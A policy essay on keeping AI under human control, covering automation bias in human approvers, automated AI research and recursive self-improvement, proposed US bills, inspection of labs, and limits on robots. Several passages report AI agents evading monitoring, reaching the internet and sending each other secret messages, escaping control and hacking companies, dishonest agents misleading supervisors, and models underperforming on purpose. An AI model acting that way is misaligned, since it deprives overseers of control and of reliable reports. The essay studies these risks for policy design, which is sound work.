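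People often follow a machine's advice even when they have the information to see that it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students using it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed the advice about 65% of the time, although reliable gauges in front of them contradicted it.

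Experts are better at catching an AI's mistakes, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with the help of suggestions they were told came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, both the least and the most experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

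A supervisor might miss a larger share of the bad requests from a good agent, because the agent would rarely make them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

None of these experiments involved AI agents, and a trained supervisor with a clear list of warning signs might do better. But supervising an agent could also be harder than checking gauges or scans, because the agent usually writes the explanation that its supervisor reads. An overconfident or dishonest agent could make a bad request look routine. The supervisor should at least see the exact payment or command as well as the agent's description of it.

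The usual legal remedy is to add another human. If two supervisors each missed 30% of bad requests and their mistakes were independent, only 9% would get past both. But two people who see the same misleading explanation will often make the same mistake, and each may assume that the other is being careful. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea".

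A better method comes from airports, where scanners sometimes insert a false image of a weapon into a picture of luggage to test whether the screener notices. A law could similarly require AI companies to add harmless fake requests to the approval queue and publish how many their supervisors caught. If a supervisor missed more than, say, one in twenty, the company would have to send that person fewer requests or run fewer agents. Regulators would then have a number for human oversight, similar to the ones Aguirre wants for machines, and a company could not pass simply by employing someone to approve every request.

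### Why tools become agents

According to an old argument, any attempt to keep AI as a tool will fail because agents earn more. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like a map service, which proposes a route and leaves the driving to the user. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that requiring a person to approve every step makes the system slower and often worse. A program that recommends share trades will lose money to one that makes them immediately. Agents can also become more capable, because they can choose which information to gather and which calculations to run.

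The market has largely confirmed this. Within a few years of the first popular chatbots, developers had turned the same kind of model into agents, and customers paid for them. Aguirre argues in *Engineering the future* that people could get almost everything they want from AI tools, though he does not deny the pressure to build agents. Doctors and scientists could still use powerful tools to speed up research, although Aguirre admits that some cures would take longer, which is "a real cost". Waiting would also preserve the option of building more autonomous systems later, which a catastrophe might remove.

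Branwen's argument also depends on agents being free to compete. Companies accept other safety rules that cost them money, such as mandatory drug trials, because their competitors have to obey them too. How much approval slows an agent depends heavily on how often it has to stop. An agent that waited five minutes after every ten-second step would spend 97% of its time waiting. If it needed approval for one step in a hundred, it would wait 23% of the time, and for one in 10,000, only 0.3%, provided that a supervisor was always available. A short list of actions requiring approval would therefore preserve most of an agent's commercial value. Companies would still press lawmakers to shorten it, because spending money and renting computers are among the things a fast agent can profit from most.

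## Can AI be kept from developing its own successors?

AI systems might design new AI models even if a person had to approve each one. Several American lawmakers want to stop companies from handing AI research over to AI. But AI takes over research one task at a time, so it is hard to say at what point a law should apply.

### How the loop works

Recursive self-improvement works as a loop. An AI system suggests a change to how a company trains its models, then writes the code and tests the change on a small model. If the change works, the company uses it to train a larger model. The new model is better at research, so it finds the next improvement sooner. People still choose many of the ideas, judge the results and decide what to train. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs its own successor with no human help. In mid-2026, Anthropic reported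 that this had not happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", as quoted by The Decoder.

The loop might not keep getting faster. AI systems that thought up a thousand experiments a day would still have to wait for chips to run them on. Researchers also tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Progress accelerates only if each new AI model adds research ability faster than the remaining improvements get harder. Some economic models still predict an acceleration that would fit many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

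Lawmakers have good reasons to restrict automated AI research before other parts of the AI supply chain. It needs no robots, so it could arrive years before automated mines or chip factories. It could also speed their arrival, if Cotra is right that the resulting AI systems would quickly learn physical jobs. A law that kept people in those jobs but ignored research might soon have to keep out far more capable machines. Inspectors would also have fewer places to visit, because only a few companies train the most capable models.

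### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic stated in a securities filing in October 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calculates that its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity over quality. Research also takes judgement about what to try next, so writing 90% of the code does not mean Claude does 90% of the research. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

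Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. To measure this, it sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the results on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Near the top of the scale, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

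The obvious weakness is that Claude graded Claude's work. The steep rise may also exaggerate the change. If Claude was already collaborating on most tasks, a modest improvement could have moved many of them into the "led" category at about the same time. That is a reason for caution about a forecast by Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

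METR, which is independent of Anthropic, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but this estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

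Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the training methods. Suppose each normally accounts for half of progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods must improve three times as fast to double the total:

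0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also need computing power. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easiest ideas have already been found.

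Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to agree with Cotra's figure. But METR (2026) found serious problems with an earlier Anthropic staff survey, including its sample size and the framing of its questions, and warned that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the square-root rule. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

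These numbers give a rough idea of how much time a ban could gain. If progress is now twice as fast as it was before AI began to help, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help progress would slow to 1.2 times the old pace. What now takes a year would take 20 months. If AI would otherwise have raised progress to ten times the old pace, a year's progress at that speed would take more than eight years under the ban. A ban that still let researchers use AI assistants would gain less time.

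### What the American proposals would do

Some of the pressure for limits comes from inside the industry. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most sweeping proposal. It would ban any AI system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It would also ban systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, according to the summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

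Another clause covers "precursor" traits, meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six listed in the bill is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include a system's ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction and modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, and Reason notes that the ban on deployment includes use inside a company.

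The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves them. The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has not become law and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

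Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. When an interviewer asked him in November how such a ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill.

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act is closer to a licensing system. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license both training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every leading AI company would report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches or activity logs would face criminal penalties. As of late September, Khanna had shared a summary of the bill but had not introduced it, according to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving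 AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its own proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December. The act would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Covering use as well as deployment could matter a great deal, because a company can use a model to design the next one without releasing it. The institute's summary lists cyberattacks, weapons and evasion of human control as the dangers, but does not single out automated research. In March 2025 the institute had given more specific advice, calling for a moratorium on future systems that might escape human control, including those able to improve or copy themselves (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The institute also lists the Pro-Human AI Declaration among its projects, but a declaration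 has no legal force.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would measure automated AI research without banning it. Federal evaluators could ask companies that have testing agreements with the government how much AI development they complete without human review, and would test whether new models could do AI research on their own. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). At least one AI company also seems open to measurement. In June, a leading developer proposed a stronger federal centre that would measure recursive self-improvement, among other things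 (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

### Where the line could run

A ban on self-improvement must be clear enough for a company to tell in advance whether it would be breaking it. The phrase "greatly accelerate" is too vague for that, and the Sanders–Casar bill does not define recursive self-improvement. Lawmakers could instead reserve a share of AI development work for people, require a person to approve each training run, or make sure that progress would slow down if the people left.

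A law that reserved half of all AI research for people could be evaded. If it counted lines of code, employees could retype what an AI had written. If it counted tasks, a lab where AI led 60 of 100 could split each of the other 40 into four, cutting AI's share to 27% without changing the work.

Reserving a share of useful output for people would limit a lab's total output, if anyone could measure useful output. If people produce *H* and the law reserves a share *s* for them, the lab's total output cannot exceed *H*/*s*. Reserving half would let the lab produce twice as much as its people, and reserving a tenth would let it produce ten times as much. But AI also raises *H*. If each researcher got five times as much done with an AI assistant, a lab that reserved half its output for people could still produce ten times as much as before AI. Anthropic's own figures illustrate the problem, since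 its models were improving about twice as fast as before when Claude led only about a quarter of the work.

Requiring sign-off on large training runs would be easier to enforce, because they are few, expensive and hard to hide. A named employee would have to approve each run before the data centre started it. But that person could sign without understanding the new model. The company could also keep a single run going indefinitely, adding new data and methods, and might then need only one signature. And it could improve a model without a large run, for example by giving it better tools or more computing time for each answer.

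A stricter version could make each approval expire after a set amount of computing. It could also require the person who signed to explain to an inspector, without help from an AI, what had changed since the last model and why people would still be able to control the new one. If nobody at the company could explain this, the company would have to wait until somebody could.

Cotra proposed testing how much AI progress depends on people, and she uses the test to make forecasts. If the leading AI company fired all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks slowed by less than 25%, she would say that AI had fully automated AI research. On Planned Obsolescence she calls this threshold "pretty arbitrary" and places it somewhat beyond parity, at a point where losing the AI systems would hurt progress more than losing the people. A law meant to keep people in charge would need to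 apply earlier. It might, for example, require that losing the staff would slow progress by at least 75%.

No company will fire its researchers to test whether its AI systems can do research without them. It could send them all on holiday for two weeks, but the systems might just finish experiments that people had planned. A longer trial would be more informative, but it would let AI do research alone, which the law is supposed to prevent. Regulators would probably have to rely on the company's estimates, which may come from the kind of staff survey that METR criticised.

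A company could also easily pass Cotra's test while AI did all the thinking. If it gave one employee the only key that starts experiments, progress would stop completely if that person left. The employee could still halt the research, but would have little basis for deciding when to do so.

The table applies these rules to three imaginary labs. In each of them, somebody signs for every training run.

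| Lab | People lead at least half the tasks | A person signs off each run | Progress slows by at least 75% without staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the research, and one employee holds the key that starts experiments | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AI does the research, and employees lead many tiny tasks | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| People lead nearly all the tasks, and AI makes them five times as productive | Passes | Passes | Passes |

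A lab that uses AI to make its people more productive obeys every rule, yet it could still develop models faster than anyone could check that they were safe. A law could limit the speed of progress instead. Anthropic's safety policy already includes a warning threshold based on that speed. The company would cross it if overall progress became twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI was plausibly the reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but the company has told investors only that it "may imminently meet" it.

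In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. An unpublished version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers could easily have imagined a much lower number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

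A company facing a legal speed limit would have an even stronger reason to choose the most favourable calculation. Regulators would therefore have to set the benchmarks and the method in advance and do the calculation themselves. They would also have to make sure the company was not hiding its best model or making it underperform on purpose.

### What inspectors could see

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so inspectors could find it in a data centre's logs and electricity use. The logs could also show which account started each experiment and how long a person looked at a proposal before approving it. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a person or an AI had the idea, because a researcher could ask an AI for suggestions on a private laptop, type one into the company's system and present it as their own.

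*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) shows what outsiders can learn from a company that cooperates. For 11 weeks, a small METR team studied data on training methods and computing power, the scores of unreleased models, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much its AI research had sped up. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. According to the assessment, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Inspectors with more access would still have to make difficult judgements.

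Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable and applies to any public system of inspection, because competitors can learn what to try from a detailed report on how AI sped up research at one company. Government inspectors could see the evidence and keep it confidential, but the public would then have to trust their conclusions.

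The amount of work AI agents do is another obstacle. In August 2026 Anthropic's monitoring system examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000. IT之家 reports that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination, and only about 50 of these go to people. If Whitesides and Harrigan's evaluators asked what share of individual agent actions a person had reviewed, the answer would be close to zero. They would learn more by asking which decisions people had made, such as which experiments to run and which results to believe.

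Inspectors who depended on a company's monitoring would also miss whatever it missed. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that over 1,000 of its agents had found a way onto the internet and were sending each other secret messages, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. An on-site inspector who read only the company's reports would have found out no sooner. To find out sooner, inspectors would need their own monitoring tools and the right to examine logs without asking first.

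### Would a ban catch the AI people already use?

Reason argues that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is almost exactly the trait it would prohibit. Other prohibited traits are even more common. Almost any fluent chatbot, for example, can deceive a person if told to. Because the bill would punish possession as well as development, it might also reach customers who run such a model on their own computers. Reason adds that the criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, and it objects to banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done.

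The last of these objections is the weakest. Governments restrict explosives before anyone sets them off, and punishing an AI company after a takeover would be impossible. The sponsors could also answer that they intend to stop some AI that already exists. They cite cases in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped human control and hacked into other companies, and they say developers have broken earlier promises to pause.

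But Casar has also said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and has spoken warmly of the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. Those statements are hard to reconcile with a ban on every system that has even one of the six traits, because a model that can write scientific software for a hospital can probably write it for an AI lab too. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

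Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by regulating what companies do with a model instead of what it can do. Anthropic could keep selling Claude to hospitals and software firms, but would need a licence to run thousands of copies on research into its successor. Khanna's summary is compatible with this approach, because the agency could approve particular activities. But companies would then have a reason to describe research as ordinary product work. An engineer who asks Claude to make a training program run 10% faster may only want to save electricity, but the same change lets the company train a larger model on the same chips.

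## Which limits on robots would help?

An AI system that had designed its own successors would still need people or machines to keep its power supply running and make its chips. Limits on robots could leave more of that work to people and give attackers fewer machines to hijack. A rule may help with only one of these. For example, a shutdown switch in every robot would help stop an attack but would not slow the replacement of technicians. A cap on yearly production of general-purpose robots would probably do the most to keep AI dependent on people, but only if specialised machines had not already taken over most of the work. Existing rules mostly restrict where robots come from, which has little effect on either problem.

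### One software update from hostile control

Vermeer and colleagues warn that a single software update might turn millions of robots against the public. They imagine an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks while other vehicles block roads to keep emergency crews out. The attack would put about a million people in danger and disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Repairs might also be slow, because robots could by then have replaced many trained repair workers.

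Strangers have already got into robots on a smaller scale. A security flaw in 2026 exposed camera feeds and room maps from thousands of household robots, according to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) cites a reported figure of up to 7,000 robots in American homes. An intruder can spy through a robot that only rolls around the floor, but could do far more with one that had hands.

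Vermeer and colleagues suggest three layers of protection. Engineers would first design robots to fail safely, by moving to the side of the road or the corner of a room and waiting there. Security measures would then protect the robots from tampering and hacking. Finally, the law could make manufacturers liable for harm, set compulsory standards and ban the most dangerous uses or combinations of features.

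They worry most about AGI in mobile robots with dexterous hands, so one of their sample rules would keep AGI out of the controllers of all mobile robots. These robots would instead run narrower software built for navigation and their particular task. Another rule would stop AGI from writing or downloading a robot's control software unless a person authorised and supervised it. Robots would accept wireless signals only from authorised controllers. They would also carry receivers for orders to shut down safely or to keep away from a place such as a refinery.

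These rules depend on one another. A general-purpose AI model in a data centre can still control a robot with a weak onboard computer. Cutting off most wireless signals would prevent this, but the robot would then need a more powerful onboard computer to do the same work. To keep general-purpose AI out of robots, the law would have to restrict both onboard computers and wireless signals, which would make the robots much less useful.

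Vermeer and colleagues would also allow software updates only while a robot is at rest and wired to an authorised charging station. This would inconvenience owners little, since most humanoids have to recharge every few hours, and it would make it harder for a hacker to reach robots one by one over the air. But if the hacker had broken into the manufacturer's systems, the charging stations would deliver the malicious update to nearly every robot within a day. A manufacturer could reduce that danger by sending each update to one robot in a hundred and waiting a week before releasing it to the rest, although this would also delay urgent security fixes.

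The same paper borrows the principle of least functionality from computer security, which means giving a machine only the features its job requires. A robot that carries trays in a hospital does not need fingers, and its manufacturer would have to justify adding them. The principle suits specialised machines but is hard to apply to humanoids, because people buy them partly for jobs they have not thought of yet.

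Vermeer and colleagues doubt that broad bans on robots would be desirable or feasible. Governments and companies would first have to agree that a ban was necessary, and in most cases the robots' benefits might well outweigh their risks. Manufacturers could then obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors would struggle to check so many machines. Vermeer and colleagues would still ban some things outright, such as armed, AGI-enabled general-purpose robots in civilian hands. They consider bans mainly as protection against hijacking, but a ban that also kept AI dependent on human technicians would have another benefit to weigh against its drawbacks.

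### What existing rules restrict

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred most new models of foreign-made mobile robots from the US market. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them, and the agency can no longer authorise these robots. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes national security agencies, which warned that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to spy on Americans.

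This is much the same danger that Vermeer and colleagues describe, but the ban depends on where a company makes a robot. According to Sidley, a robot is exempt if the company makes it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that will rise to 75% in 2029. This test can exempt an American humanoid with strong hands, a powerful onboard computer and no shutdown switch, but not a Japanese delivery robot that is only a box on wheels.

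The ban covers only robots that move along the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds and have sensors, a network connection and controlling software. It excludes fixed industrial robots, so robot arms bolted to a factory floor should be exempt, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. A company could still import thousands of arms for an automated factory, even if the factory makes humanoid robots.

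Companies can also still sell some foreign mobile robots in the United States. According to the FCC's fact sheet (2026), retailers may keep selling models the agency had already authorised, and the ban does not affect federal government purchases. A foreign manufacturer can also ask the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for an exemption, but it must submit a plan to move production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists five rounds of exemptions for robots between 18 September and 2 December. By late November, 71 companies had won exemptions for robots, drones, routers or power inverters, and had promised to invest $4.4 billion and create 4,700 jobs, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

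Some of that money will presumably pay for new robot factories, as supporters of the ban hope. In a statement published by the FCC, Chris Griswold of the think tank American Compass wrote that America "cannot reindustrialize or win the race for technological dominance without advanced robotics".

The US soon made an exception to its foreign robot ban for a chip-maker, although chip-making is where limits on robots might do most to keep AI dependent on people. Intel told the FCC that its machines might not get equipment updates, which could hinder US chip production (Hess, 2026, *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban*). Within days, the FCC granted a one-year waiver to prevent disruption for Intel's customers (Reuters, 2026, *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*). The waiver was sensible for a policy meant to strengthen American industry, but if the aim were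 to keep people essential to AI, chip factories would be among the last places to exempt.

The FCC's existing rules would have stopped authorised foreign robots from receiving even security fixes, so on the day of the ban it also waived those rules for protective updates until at least January 2029. Attackers can use software updates to compromise robots, but without updates, a robot's existing security flaws remain unfixed.

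The ban will probably not reduce the number of robots in the world by much. China has roughly 85% of the humanoid market according to *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026), and 95% according to Koetsier's report on the first half of 2026. Unitree and AGIBOT, both Chinese, each shipped more than 5,000 of the roughly 15,000 humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most. Kangyuxiao Li, a Morningstar analyst, told Chan that the ban would protect American developers from price competition but would not materially slow China, which has a huge manufacturing base and other export markets.

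Other measures are narrower. The GUARD Act, which the House of Representatives passed in July as part of the annual defence bill, would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). This would keep some potentially hostile machines out of military bases, where they would be especially dangerous. But it would not limit how many American humanoids the armed forces could buy, including ones that replaced soldiers who might refuse an order.

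In California, San Mateo County's supervisors asked their staff to draft an ordinance that would require companies to buy permits before using humanoid robots commercially. Supervisor Ray Mueller, who wrote the resolution, said it was not meant to prohibit the robots or even put guardrails on them, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*. The county would use the permits to learn where the robots were and to pay for fighting battery fires. Such a record could still help keep humans in control, because a government has to count robots before it can enforce a limit on them.

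China's industry ministry published a national framework for humanoid robot standards in early 2026. It covers components, computing, complete machines and applications, as well as safety and ethics. Common standards for parts usually make products cheaper, so the framework may help humanoids spread faster. It could also make them easier to control, because a government that already sets standards for every humanoid could add a requirement for a shutdown receiver.

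### A cap on numbers

A government could cap the number of general-purpose robots. The right cap would depend heavily on how much work specialised machines do. If robots work as fast as people and run day and night, each can replace about four workers. The table uses this ratio for the earlier example of an AI supply chain that needs ten million people.

| Share of the work done by specialised machines | People still needed | General-purpose robots that could replace them |
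|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 2.5 million |
| 90% | 1 million | 250,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 2,500 |

A cap of one million humanoid robots would keep most of these people essential if specialised machines did none of the work, but it would protect nobody once those machines did 90% of it. If they did 99%, the world would need fewer humanoids than manufacturers will probably ship this year, although today's models are not skilled enough for most of the jobs. Lee expects companies to prefer simple specialised machines anyway, and a cap on humanoids would give them another reason to do so. A regulator would therefore have to lower the cap as other automation advanced, when companies would most want it raised.

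The robots would also have to be in the right places. Cleaning robots spread across a million homes would not keep a chip factory running unless an AI system that had taken control could gather and retrain them. A separate limit on robots in factories, mines and power plants would keep AI dependent on human workers while restricting households less, but it would leave the household robots available to such a system.

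A cap on annual production would be easier to enforce than a cap on ownership, because inspectors would have to watch a few dozen factories and not millions of owners. It would also prevent the kind of growth in which robots keep doubling. If factories may make *P* robots a year and each lasts *L* years, the total levels off at:

*N* = *P* × *L*

If the law capped production at 100,000 robots a year and each robot worked for five years, there would never be more than 500,000 in use at once. Manufacturers would respond by making each robot last longer and do more. A machine with six arms might count as one robot, so the law would have to count arms or limit size. Owners could also keep old robots running by replacing nearly all their parts, unless the cap covered spare parts too.

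### A cap on capability

Limits on capability would apply to each robot, however many there were. A government might restrict how fast a robot moves, how hard it grips or how precisely it can use its hands. Such limits should be built into the robot's body wherever possible. If only software limits a strong, dexterous robot, an attacker can remove the limit by changing the software.

A company could get around a ban on machines that both move around and handle objects by dividing the work. Wheeled carts could bring parts to fixed arms, and conveyors could carry away the finished products. Together, these machines could do most of what a room full of humanoids could, without any one of them breaking the ban. Regulating finger design would also be a poor choice, since much industrial work may not need human-like hands.

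Dividing the work is much harder outside a purpose-built factory. Someone who repairs a flooded pump in a mine may have to climb down a ladder, move some debris, find the fault and free a rusted bolt. The owner cannot send the pump down a line of simple machines, and replacing the mine with one designed for such machines might take many years. A capability cap would therefore do most to preserve human work in repairs and in older buildings, where a robot has to be both mobile and good with its hands. An AI system would also need the people who do this work soonest if its equipment began to fail.

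The cap would become less effective as companies designed new plants around machines. They could put the parts that wear out in standard cartridges that a fixed arm could replace. Some companies might also run spare machines in parallel and throw away any that broke. Both methods would cost more than having a humanoid robot make the repairs, but a company that wanted to employ fewer people might pay for them.

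A capability cap also has to keep working as AI improves. A clumsy gripper may become useful with better software, just as surgeons can do delicate work with simple instruments. Regulators could test robots each year with the best available AI, including models the manufacturer does not plan to use. They could then tighten the limits for new robots if necessary, but they could not easily weaken robots people had already bought.

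### Remote shutdown

Remote shutdown would cost owners little, because robots could do useful work until a person with the right authority ordered them to stop. Owners would therefore have almost no reason to switch to specialised machines, but the robots' continued work also means that the limit would not keep any technicians employed. It would protect only against an attack, and only if somebody noticed the attack and could still send the order.

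An attacker would try to block the shutdown order or get hold of the keys. If robots stop when they receive a signal, jamming the signal keeps them running. Robots would be safer if they needed fresh permission every few hours and stopped when none arrived, because jamming would then stop them. But anyone with a powerful enough jammer could also halt hospital robots or block a road with stalled machines. Vermeer and colleagues point out that stopping can itself be dangerous, since a drone needs somewhere to land. They suggest that a malfunctioning robot should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go to a safe place to wait for repair.

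The receiver would have to control the power to the motors directly, through a part that software updates cannot change. Even then, a hijacked robot with good hands might remove the receiver from another robot. And if just 0.1% of ten million robots failed to stop when ordered, 10,000 would still be moving.

Specialised machines create fewer problems here. A person can stop a row of fixed arms by cutting the power to the building. The harder problem is that people may be unable to manage without the machines. If robots ran the water supply and nobody remembered how to do it, an official might hesitate to shut them down even during an attack. Regular drills, in which human crews take over for a day, would show whether people could still shut the robots down and manage without them, and would keep some people in practice.

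### A ban on robots building robots

A ban on robots building robots would target the start of an industrial explosion. Taken literally, it would close almost every robot factory, because industrial arms and automatic machine tools already make many of the parts. If it covered only humanoids and other general-purpose robots, companies could keep building robots by using more of those specialised machines. Substitution is therefore a bigger problem for this ban than for the other limits. The ban would also have to cover whole networks of factories, because robots could multiply even if no single robot built a complete copy of itself.

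A more practical rule would require a certain amount of human work in each robot. If the law requires *h* hours for each one and every worker supplies 2,000 hours a year, then *W* workers can make:

*P* = 2,000 × *W* / *h*

If each robot required 100 hours of human work, 50,000 workers could make a million robots a year, and making 100 million would take five million workers. Specialised machines could still make most of the parts, but they could not replace the required hours, so companies would have to hire more workers to expand production. A government would see this hiring long before the robots appeared.

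A company could evade this quota, like any other, by paying people to stand beside a machine. To prevent that, the human work would have to be a step the factory could not complete without people, such as assembling and adjusting the robots' hands. Inspectors could check that the site had no machine for that step. This would limit even an AI system that ignored the law, because there would be no complete automated production line for it to take over.

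The weakness is that a good enough general-purpose robot could do the missing step. A capability cap could help by keeping robots too imprecise to assemble their own hands. That is a much clearer standard than "dangerous capability", and a laboratory could test it by giving a robot the parts and the best available AI. But some of the most valuable jobs, including chip-making repairs, may need hands that are about as precise. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to give up using robots for those jobs or allow exceptions, and an AI system seeking self-sufficiency could use any robot they exempted.

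### Would robots only spread faster later?

Critics of a limit could argue that it would create an overhang. AI would keep improving while robots remained scarce, so when the limit broke, robots would spread much faster than they otherwise would have, and much more capable AI would control them. Without the limit, society might have learned from accidents and attempted hijackings while robots were few and their software was weak.

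A limit on robots that eventually collapses could still delay their growth, but it could also make that growth more sudden. Suppose there are 20,000 useful robots, and without a limit their number would double every year for six years, after which better AI would cut the doubling time to four months. There would be about ten million robots after seven years. If a limit held the number at 20,000 for six years and then collapsed, reaching ten million would take nine years. The limit would gain two years, but the whole increase would happen in three years instead of seven, leaving people less time to react.

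The limit would bring the date forward only if the number of robots doubled about every six weeks after the limit collapsed. That seems unlikely if companies had to build the factories first, but more plausible if they had spent the six years stockpiling motors and hands, or if car factories were ready to switch to making robots within months. A limit on finished robots alone would encourage such stockpiling. A limit that also covered the main parts and the factories that make them would leave less to release at once.

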